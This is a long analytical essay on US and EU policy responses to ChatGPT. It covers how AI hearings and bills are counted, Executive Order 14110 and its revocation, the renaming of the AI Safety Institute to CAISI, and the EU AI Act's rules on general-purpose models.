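It is also hard to decide what counts as an AI hearing. The online tracker *Hearings* includes any meeting with AI in its title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed a House hearing on partnerships between banks and financial technology firms because the subcommittee holding it had "Artificial Intelligence" in its name. It also listed "Court Packing: A Threat to the Supreme Court's Legitimacy", held by a Judiciary subcommittee whose remit includes AI. This kind of count rises whenever Congress adds AI to a subcommittee's name, even if no more hearings are about AI.

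A yearly count of hearings doesn't show changes in their tone or in the policies legislators favor. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from Chamber of Progress, covers 28 hearings from that year. The group, which technology companies fund, reported that legislators began the year playing deepfake audio clips and discussing a new federal agency for AI, but by December preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, according to risk. This description needs some caution because the group's members had reason to welcome the change.

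The financial crisis is a useful comparison. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, shows that the House Financial Services Committee held more hearings, with more witnesses at each, between 2007 and 2013. In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a major banking statute. A burst of hearings can therefore accompany a change in the law, but in that case the harm was already enormous and the committee had direct authority over the industry responsible. AI falls under many committees, each of which can hold hearings but cannot pass a bill on the whole subject.

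### Bills and laws

Members of Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, and both chambers passed four of them, less than 2 percent. That rate is close to normal, because Congress passes only a small percentage of bills on any subject. People often cite such figures to show that Congress talks about AI and does nothing, but the number of laws and their content are better evidence of whether it acts.

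One proposal can also count as several bills. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual sexual images, including AI fakes. Its sponsors introduced it in both the House and the Senate in 2024, and again in 2025 after the first bills died at the end of that Congress. A keyword search could therefore find four bills for this one law. It is the only enacted law in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on 3 August 2026, though the tracker covers only selected topics.

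Very large bills cause the opposite error. Stanford HAI's 2025 report warns that it may undercount laws because Congress folds many smaller bills into the annual defence authorisation act, which counts as one law. Such an act may include AI provisions that last for years.

The counts also change when researchers revise their methods. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier edition of the AI Index for counts of 88 federal bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, while the 2025 edition gives 171 for 2023. The 2025 edition lists 27 AI laws in the United States between 2016 and 2024, but the 2026 edition lists only 25, despite covering one more year. Russia ties for second place with 20 laws in the 2025 edition, but the 2026 edition includes it among countries that passed very few, if any. The 2026 edition uses a different source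 and covers only the G20 countries. Combining figures from the two editions could therefore show a fall in lawmaking that never happened.

None of these counts separates measures that tighten the rules from measures that loosen them. The number of federal regulations that mention AI more than doubled from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, then held steady at 58 in 2025, even though the change of president in January 2025 had reversed the direction of policy. The 2025 total includes both President Trump's order to remove barriers to AI development and an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, which the new administration rescinded in May.

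### Which events officials noticed

Counting shows when officials talked about AI more, but not why. Reading their documents for the events they mention can tell us more. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) does this for 63 documents, about 2,300 pages, that the US government had listed as key to its AI strategy. The documents date from 2016 to 2020, so they show what officials noticed before ChatGPT.

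Schiff labelled each relevant paragraph by the problems, solutions and events in it. He separated events about harm or protest from those he called traditional, which covered technical advances, AI victories in games, warnings from experts, moves by rival countries, and adoption by industry or government. Ten documents cited an event about harm or protest, while 40 cited a traditional one. Traditional events accounted for nearly 96 percent of all mentions. Although 57 of the 63 documents discussed ethics, officials hardly referred to the wrongful arrests, biased hiring software or self-driving car crashes in the news in those years.

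Schiff used a much looser definition of a focusing event than Birkland's, and under it officials cited events often, usually as signs of progress or competition. The finding is sometimes summarised as showing that AI policy made little use of focusing events, but that is true only of harmful ones. This fits the suggestion that AI works more like Kingdon's example of the CAT scanner than like an oil spill. When a machine beats a champion at a board game, it makes a vague idea concrete, but the idea may be that the country is falling behind.

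Only one person labelled the documents, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have agreed. Most of the documents come from executive agencies, which may be less inclined than members of Congress to mention a scandal. Members of Congress may have reacted to the wrongful arrests in hearings that Schiff did not study.

### Whether the public leads Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public attention to AI predicts attention in Congress. For 2017 to 2019, he compared weekly totals of tweets with the hashtag #AI (about 4.9 million in all), tweets about AI by members of Congress, and *New York Times* articles containing "artificial intelligence". His models accounted for each series' own past, because two series that both rise for years can look related even when they are not.

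In weeks when public tweets about AI were one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI, or 22.4 percent above their normal level. Higher congressional tweeting went with only a 2.4 percent increase in public tweets. Higher *New York Times* coverage went with a 13.1 percent increase in congressional tweets. A second model, used to test whether one group's tweets came before another's, gave similar results, with the public accounting for 9 or 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention.

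Schiff expected the public to have the most influence on questions of ethics, but found a significant effect only for tweets about AI in general and about its economic benefits. The estimate for ethics was 13.1 percent, large enough that a real effect can't be ruled out, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018, who stand in for the public here, were probably mostly technology workers, marketers and enthusiasts, so the result may show Congress following the industry's conversation. Schiff also warns that the results don't prove cause, because an outside event could have prompted the public and Congress in the same week. A focusing event is that kind of outside event. The data also end three years before ChatGPT, when far fewer Americans had used such a system.

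### What a punctuation looks like in numbers

The witness counts look like a good example of the sudden jumps in Baumgartner and Jones's theory. The count rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023, an increase of 628 percent. Between 2017 and 2022 it had grown from 5 to 18, an average of about 29 percent a year. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell by 22 percent but remained more than five times the 2022 level.

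Researchers test for punctuated equilibrium by collecting many changes and calculating their kurtosis, which is roughly a measure of how much of the variation comes from a few extreme changes. If one committee's activity goes up or down by 20 percent every year, while another's barely moves for nine years and then quadruples, the second has the higher kurtosis. The calculation averages the fourth power of each change's distance from the average change, then divides by the square of the average squared distance. The fourth power makes the changes farthest from the average count for far more than the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and policy that stands still and then jumps should have a higher one.

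The years 2022 to 2025 give only three yearly changes, which is far too few for measuring kurtosis. The kurtosis of three numbers is always exactly 1.5, unless all three are the same. Going back to 2017 gives eight changes, whose kurtosis cannot exceed about 6.1. One jump and seven equal changes would produce that maximum, so the result would only confirm a jump already visible in the list.

The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* reports how many hearings the House Agriculture Committee held in each two-year Congress since 2001.

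| Congress | Hearings | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | 23 | |
| 2003–04 | 20 | −13% |
| 2005–06 | 30 | +50% |
| 2007–08 | 15 | −50% |
| 2009–10 | 23 | +53% |
| 2011–12 | 16 | −30% |
| 2013–14 | 5 | −69% |
| 2015–16 | 39 | +680% |
| 2017–18 | 20 | −49% |
| 2019–20 | 3 | −85% |
| 2021–22 | 26 | +767% |
| 2023–24 | 19 | −27% |

Two of these increases are bigger than the 628 percent jump in AI witnesses, although hardly anybody thinks of 2015 or 2021 as a turning point in farm policy. Both followed a very low number. The count also leaves out subcommittee hearings, so the committee may seem inactive when it has only moved its work. Because an increase has no limit while a decrease can never be more than 100 percent, percentage changes exaggerate growth from a small base, such as the one AI had in 2022.

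The kurtosis of the eleven changes is about 3.7, slightly above that of a bell curve. If the committee had held ten hearings in 2019 and 2020 instead of three, the kurtosis would be about 7.5, and a nearly ordinary series would become a strongly punctuated one. Because a few hearings can change the result this much, researchers in this field pool hundreds or thousands of changes from many subjects over several decades. AI policy is a single subject with a short history, so it has far fewer changes to measure.

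A better sign of a punctuation is that the new level lasts. The Agriculture Committee's hearings fell by about half in the Congress after the 2015 jump, whereas the number of AI witnesses was down by about a fifth two years after its peak. The smaller decline is some evidence of a lasting change, but Congress has not yet had a long period without an alarming AI event, when its interest might fade.

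### Why before and after does not prove cause

Hatz and colleagues came close to directly measuring officials' views before and after ChatGPT's release. They asked the same questions of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. In 2022, 37 percent of the officials thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be positive and 35 percent thought it would be negative. In 2023, 22 percent expected a positive effect and 55 percent a negative one.

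With samples of this size, chance alone would very rarely produce an 18-point difference, so officials' opinions almost certainly changed. The researchers say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, companies also released the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Google's Bard and GPT-4, and prominent researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. The second survey came about six months after ChatGPT, so it measures the combined effect of all these events and the public argument about them. Wider support for regulation also does not mean that officials expected to act on it, as 57 percent thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

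The congressional calendar also affects counts of bills. Unfinished bills die at the end of each two-year Congress, and members usually introduce more in the first year of a new one. Because 2022 was the second year of one Congress and 2023 was the first year of the next, some of the increase from 88 bills to 181 would have happened even if OpenAI had released nothing. The further rise in 2024 is better evidence of real interest because 2024 was a second year. Republicans also took control of the House from Democrats in January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT came out, so new chairs were choosing the subjects of hearings.

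The choice of event also creates a bias. Researchers study ChatGPT because attention rose after its release, but there are few before-and-after studies of releases like GPT-3, which impressed experts in 2020 and had little effect on Congress. Looking only at releases that were followed by a surge in attention makes it seem that releases cause surges.

ChatGPT became available in every American state on the same day, so no state can serve as a comparison the way states without a mass shooting did for Luca and colleagues. Suter and colleagues' four legislatures do not provide one either, since the release, the other new models and the open letter reached all four at around the same time. Studying four legislatures does make it much less likely that a purely American cause, such as the change of House majority, explains the whole surge.

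Researchers can improve on year-to-year comparisons by extending the trend from before the release and measuring how far later figures rise above it, which would account for the growth in 2019 and 2020. They can also use daily or weekly figures, because a jump within days of a release is harder to attribute to an election or a new Congress. For a particular law, dated drafts are often the best evidence. If one draft of a bill has no rules on general-purpose models, the next adds them, and the drafters cite a particular release, that is much stronger evidence that the release caused the change than any yearly total.

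## ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Washington, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eleven months later, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Congress held dozens of hearings in those two years but passed no general law on AI safety. Some of what the executive branch built remained after the revocation, most visibly the government's office for testing models.

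### From the chatbot to the order

Congress noticed ChatGPT quickly, at first partly as a curiosity. In January 2023, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced a resolution on AI that ChatGPT had written. On 8 March, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina read an opening statement at a House Oversight hearing and later revealed that ChatGPT had written it, according to Courthouse News' *AI experts warn against abdicating regulation to Big Tech*. At the same hearing, one witness, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist Aleksander Mądry, warned Congress not to let AI companies regulate themselves, as it had let social media companies do. Another, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, asked for rules on the government's own use of AI. A 2020 law already required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal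 agencies, to write such rules.

A Senate committee held its own AI hearing that day. Both hearings came fourteen weeks after ChatGPT's release and six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March, so GPT-4 cannot have prompted them. Its release did add to the alarm. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. At a hearing that July, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Two of the letter's signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified there, though both were eminent enough to have been there without the letter.

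The best-known hearing took place on 16 May 2023, before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. He opened with a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had drafted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, favoured safety reviews like the FDA's reviews of drugs.

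At the House Science Committee's hearing on 22 June, the chairman, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, asked how Congress could support AI innovation in the national interest. He cited a study that found nine of the ten universities publishing the most AI papers were Chinese. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, argued that a major AI accident could destroy America's lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. Among other things, he proposed that companies report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10^26 operations (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). The executive order issued four months later used the same number.

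The White House moved faster than either chamber of Congress. Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. On 21 July, the administration announced promises from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added that the administration was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. That week, during an international AI safety summit in Britain, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

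### What the companies promised

The seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments. They would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also committed to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

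The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4, which the text named. They therefore did not cover the models that had caused the alarm. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

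A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a company that guards its weights well has good reasons not to describe how. The commitment on securing weights also barely applies to some signatories, which hardly develop models at all. The 17 percent score is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not check the companies' security, but not that the security was bad. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises either. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because a company earned the same point for a practice it would have followed anyway.

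Kingdon's account of closing policy windows suggests that company promises can take the pressure off legislators. The White House still issued its executive order about three months after the companies made their commitments. The companies meant the commitments to be temporary, saying they would keep them until regulations on the same matters came into force. Congress passed no law afterward, but that could have happened without the commitments.

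### What the order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) ran to dozens of pages and covered workers, civil rights, privacy, competition and the government's own use of AI. Its main requirement for AI developers was to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets, and evading human control by deception.

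Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Until Commerce settled on a permanent definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, and real training runs are slower. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with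 about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the general model threshold. Like the July commitments, the reporting duty applied to later models rather than the one that had alarmed people.

The order did not require any company to run a test, meet a standard or delay a release. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had chosen to run. A company that ran no tests would have complied by reporting that, though the report would have been embarrassing.

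The reporting duty in Biden's executive order rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Act also lets them demand information from companies, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal. Critics thought Biden was stretching a law about wartime supply into a system for overseeing a civilian industry. The administration argued that the government needs to know about technology that could help people build weapons, and that collecting this information is an ordinary use of the Act. No court settled the question while the order was in force.

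The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful for cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. These rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents extra powers once they have declared a national emergency, in this case one over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. Biden had to notify Congress of this part of the order, so the order also appears as *House Document 118-75*.

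### Why an order was the easier route

Biden could issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, and agencies had already prepared much of the material. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, following a law Congress passed in 2020, and the order directed the agency to write a companion for generative AI. The White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights eight weeks before ChatGPT came out.

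Matheny's testimony shows where part of the policy stream came from. RAND's proposals included reporting large training runs and screening cloud customers, and versions of both ideas appeared in the order. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft it. Matheny and RAND fit Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur well, although the shared threshold alone would be weak evidence of their influence, since specialists were already discussing similar thresholds. Matheny had also suggested a much stronger rule, ensuring that developers assess risks before training very large models and test them before release, but the order contained no such general duty.

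Presidents can generally use only the powers that earlier laws gave them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed Biden to collect information from AI companies, but no statute allowed the government to refuse a licence for a model. An executive order also cannot provide new money, and a later president can cancel it. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to cancel Biden's order.

### Why Congress stopped at a roadmap

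Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer decided that senators needed to understand AI before they legislated. With a fellow Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, he held nine closed forums between September and December 2023. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, alongside union leaders and civil rights campaigners. In May 2024, the four senators published a roadmap. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence, and asked Senate committees to consider legislation on many subjects. It left the choices about safety rules for frontier models to the committees.

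Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The first three covered general rules, the fourth journalism, the fifth election deepfakes, and the sixth warnings from industry insiders. The problem stream therefore held many concerns, which would have needed different laws. ChatGPT had made all these concerns more vivid, but unlike the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937, it did not produce an identifiable group of victims.

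The policy stream had plenty of ideas and few finished bills. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models. Their proposal was a one-page outline, and it conflicted with the use-by-use approach that IBM and many Republicans preferred. Congress had no equivalent of the drug bill that Kefauver had ready before the thalidomide scandal.

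Still, the lack of drafts is only part of the explanation, because some modest bills were ready. One bipartisan bill would have created a national pool of computing power for academic researchers, which Shahin Farshchi, an investor, had urged the House Science Committee to authorise in June 2023. In 2024, committees in both chambers also approved bills to establish the AI Safety Institute, or a similar body, in law. None of these bills became law before that Congress ended.

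That points to the politics stream and to institutional friction. Republicans controlled the House, Democrats held the Senate narrowly, and a contested Senate bill generally needs sixty votes. With a presidential election coming, each party could hope for better terms by waiting. A bipartisan House task force recommended in December 2024 that Congress proceed step by step and sector by sector. By then, Donald Trump had won the election after promising to remove Biden's AI rules. Biden's executive order may also have relieved some of the pressure on Congress, as Kingdon would expect, but there is no good way to tell how much.

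Politics seems the strongest of the three explanations. A general safety statute lacked both an agreed problem and a finished text, and either gap could explain its failure, but the smaller bills had an agreed problem and a finished text and also failed.

### What survived the change of president

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's executive orders. The emergency-powers law that had required Biden to notify Congress of Executive Order 14110 also required notice of its revocation, which the White House gave in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

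Cancelling an executive order does not automatically undo what agencies have done under it. Three days after the cancellation, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) directed officials to review every action taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "dominance" in AI. The results varied considerably.

The reporting duty under the order lapsed. Commerce had begun collecting information from developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. The proposed rules on cloud customers were also unfinished. A future president could impose the duty again, since the Defense Production Act had not changed.

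The rules for the government's own use of AI survived in altered form. Trump's order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB replaced them slightly late, in April 2025, but kept agencies' chief AI officers, their public lists of AI uses, and extra checks on uses with serious consequences for people. Statutes partly explain what survived. The 2020 law that Hickok mentioned at the first hearing required OMB to issue guidance regardless of who was president, and a 2022 law required the lists. The chief AI officer position, however, came from Biden's order.

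Biden's order had told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of the research computing programme while the bill to make it permanent waited in Congress, and the foundation was still running the pilot later in 2025. The programme gives researchers something they want and imposes no duties on companies.

The Department of Homeland Security ended all its advisory committee memberships in January 2025, including those on its AI safety and security advisory board.

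Nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo them. The commitments carried no penalties or monitoring, so a new president had little to cancel.

The AI Safety Institute is the most interesting survivor because it looked so vulnerable. When the Department of Commerce named Elizabeth Kelly its first director in February 2024, it said the institute had been set up at Biden's direction to support duties under his executive order. Congress had not established the institute by statute, though lawmakers had given it $10 million in the 2024 budget, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. By Lewis's figures on agency closures, an office like this was at high risk of closure once a president from the other party took over and his party controlled both chambers of Congress.

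On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes the use of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security and promises that such standards will no longer limit innovators, although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also said CAISI would keep AI systems secure by national security standards.

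Comparing the two announcements shows what changed:

| | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models, and provide places for researchers to test emerging risks and known harms | Evaluate models for national security risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing; ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Voluntary standards, mainly on security |
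| Abroad | Work with similar institutes in allied countries, including Britain's | Resist "burdensome" foreign regulation; assess rivals' AI systems |
| Companies | Partners, along with academics and campaigners | CAISI is industry's main contact in government for testing |

CAISI kept testing for dangerous capabilities on the same voluntary terms, but dropped the authentication of AI content and the wider concern with harms to society. In Peters and Hogwood's terms, this change falls between maintenance and succession. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called it a continuation of the core mission and credited support from both parties and from industry. That description is fair for the testing but generous about the rest. CAISI was still operating in 2026.

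Several things seem to have protected the institute, though one office's survival cannot refute Lewis's averages. The institute was small, companies found it useful, and it sat inside an old agency that had its own statutory job of writing standards. Its supporters could also describe the same tests as protection against weapons and as help for American industry, so a new policy image gave the new administration a reason to keep it.

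### Who gained from the window

*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) treats ChatGPT as a focusing event that mainly benefited large technology companies. It argues that a few companies now influence all three of Kingdon's streams, which his theory treats as largely independent. The companies affect what counts as a problem by hiring leading researchers, funding academic work and advertising in the news media. They affect which policies look feasible because governments already depend on their digital infrastructure. In politics, they lobby, finance political actors and exchange staff with government. On this account, ChatGPT's release strengthened their influence because governments wanted generative AI and few others could supply it. *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, by the campaign group DataEthics, quotes another claim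 from the article, that these companies could use AI to spot emerging policy issues in large amounts of data and frame them first.

Parts of the Washington record fit this well. The White House began by meeting the chief executives of four AI companies, and its first concrete result was a list of commitments from those companies and three others. Farshchi told the House Science Committee that Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investors' own computing services. This is the dependence on infrastructure that Khanal and colleagues describe. By the summer of 2025, the one general duty on developers of frontier models had lapsed, and the remaining arrangements for those models were voluntary.

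Other evidence fits poorly with the claim that ChatGPT increased the companies' power. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency and did not get one. IBM opposed the idea at the same hearing, so the large technology companies did not share one position. The reporting duty seems to have owed more to RAND than to any company, and Biden's order told agencies to address dominant firms' control of chips, computing power, cloud storage and data. The duty ended because of an election, which would have put the defeated party's order at risk whatever the companies wanted. Access to officials also does not necessarily bring influence over their decisions. Showing that ChatGPT increased the companies' power would require measuring that power before and after its release, which a summary of how they act in each stream does not do.

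Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) are more careful in their follow-up, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*. They still argue that these companies can change how policy windows open and who uses them, but add that the effects depend on institutional and political constraints. Taeihagh told his employer, the National University of Singapore, that governments and companies had moved towards "symbiosis", although a public backlash could still stop the companies. This version of the argument fits events in Washington better, but it is compatible with many more outcomes.

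*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the companies' influence more closely, using about fifteen hours of testimony from the six Senate hearings. Leach grouped statements by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead to protect American values. On the benefits, for example, Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not. At the July hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

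The case on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA saying the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke in May and Dally in September, and Courthouse News had reported the phrase from the House hearing in March. Senators may have picked up the cliché from industry at some point, but not from Dally's testimony, and nearly everyone in the debate was using it.

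Leach also writes that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and counts ten industry representatives among sixteen. The paper's appendix, however, lists 21 witnesses and labels eight of them, or 38 percent, only as "tech industry". Counting everyone with any past or present industry label gives thirteen, but that includes Marcus and Bengio, who came to warn about AI, and former insiders at the last hearing who came to criticise their old employers. Industry representation was strongest at the first three hearings, when senators were discussing general rules and five of the nine witnesses came from industry. These counts support the claim that companies had a large voice, though not the only one, at the most important moment.

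Leach does not report how often each of the three ideas came up or how often witnesses challenged it, so it is unclear how dominant they were. The senators who heard most of this testimony did not all draw the conclusion industry might have wanted. Leach says that Blumenthal would not consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power, but the licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley published after two of the hearings would have let a public body withhold permission from the largest developers. The plan never became a bill that both chambers could pass, and these hearings offer little evidence about why the rest of Congress did not take it up.

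| Entry | ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Washington |
|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023; an open letter asked for a pause eight days later |
| Attention | The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023 |
| Agenda | First hearings on 8 March 2023; witnesses at AI hearings in Congress rose from 18 in 2022 to 131 in 2023; nine closed Senate forums |
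| Decision | Voluntary commitments (July 2023), Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) and the AI Safety Institute (November 2023); a Senate roadmap (May 2024) but no general safety statute |
| What remained | The testing office, renamed CAISI and with a narrower task; revised rules for federal agencies' own use of AI; the research computing pilot; commitments that nobody monitors. The order and its reporting duty are gone |

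## ChatGPT in Brussels, London and Beijing

ChatGPT became news in most capitals within the same few weeks, so comparing governments' responses comes close to an experiment with the event held constant. China had binding rules on generative AI in force eight and a half months after the release. The European Union took thirty-two months and put its rules in a chapter of a statute it was already negotiating when ChatGPT appeared. The United Kingdom still has no such rules four years later, though by the end of 2023 it had a state institute for testing frontier models. Much of the difference comes from what each government had ready at the time of the release.

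### Brussels: a chapter in an open bill

The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, placing heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leaving most others alone. A chatbot is hard to classify this way because the same model can screen job applicants or write a wedding speech.

EU officials had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. The Council, where member governments negotiate, had been discussing general-purpose systems since late 2021. It included rules on them in its position of 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but diplomats had settled the text in November. The rules were thin because they would have applied high-risk duties to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had worked out how.

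ChatGPT's effect is clearest in the European Parliament, which was still writing its position when the chatbot was released. The text that Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 had a new article on foundation models, which would have required developers to assess and reduce risks, document each model and register it. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. Parliament's press release gave ChatGPT as its example of such a model. The draft from six months earlier had treated foundation models as a side question, which suggests that ChatGPT prompted the more detailed rules.

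The chapter was nearly dropped again in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules on models. The start-ups Aleph Alpha, from Germany, and Mistral, from France, had lobbied against binding rules. Mistral's founders had started the company only that April, in the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. The release of ChatGPT had therefore strengthened both the demand for rules and the opposition to them.

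In December 2023, negotiators compromised on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and it came into force that August. SecurityWeek described the Act as covering high-risk uses and "a new class of generative AI systems like ChatGPT".

Developers of general-purpose models must now keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are mostly exempt from the documentation and information duties. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

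The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order and low enough to cover GPT-4, which fell below the American threshold. However, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

Gao (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the duties applied from 2 August 2025 but the Commission's powers to investigate and punish began a year later, on 2 August 2026. About three weeks before the duties began, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

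The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a developer to change a model or withdraw it from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

Companies had complained for years about the cost of the Act, and the technical standards they needed to comply were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amending regulation appeared on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

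The omnibus delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. Companies whose image or text generators were already on the market got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the output. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus also added new bans and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

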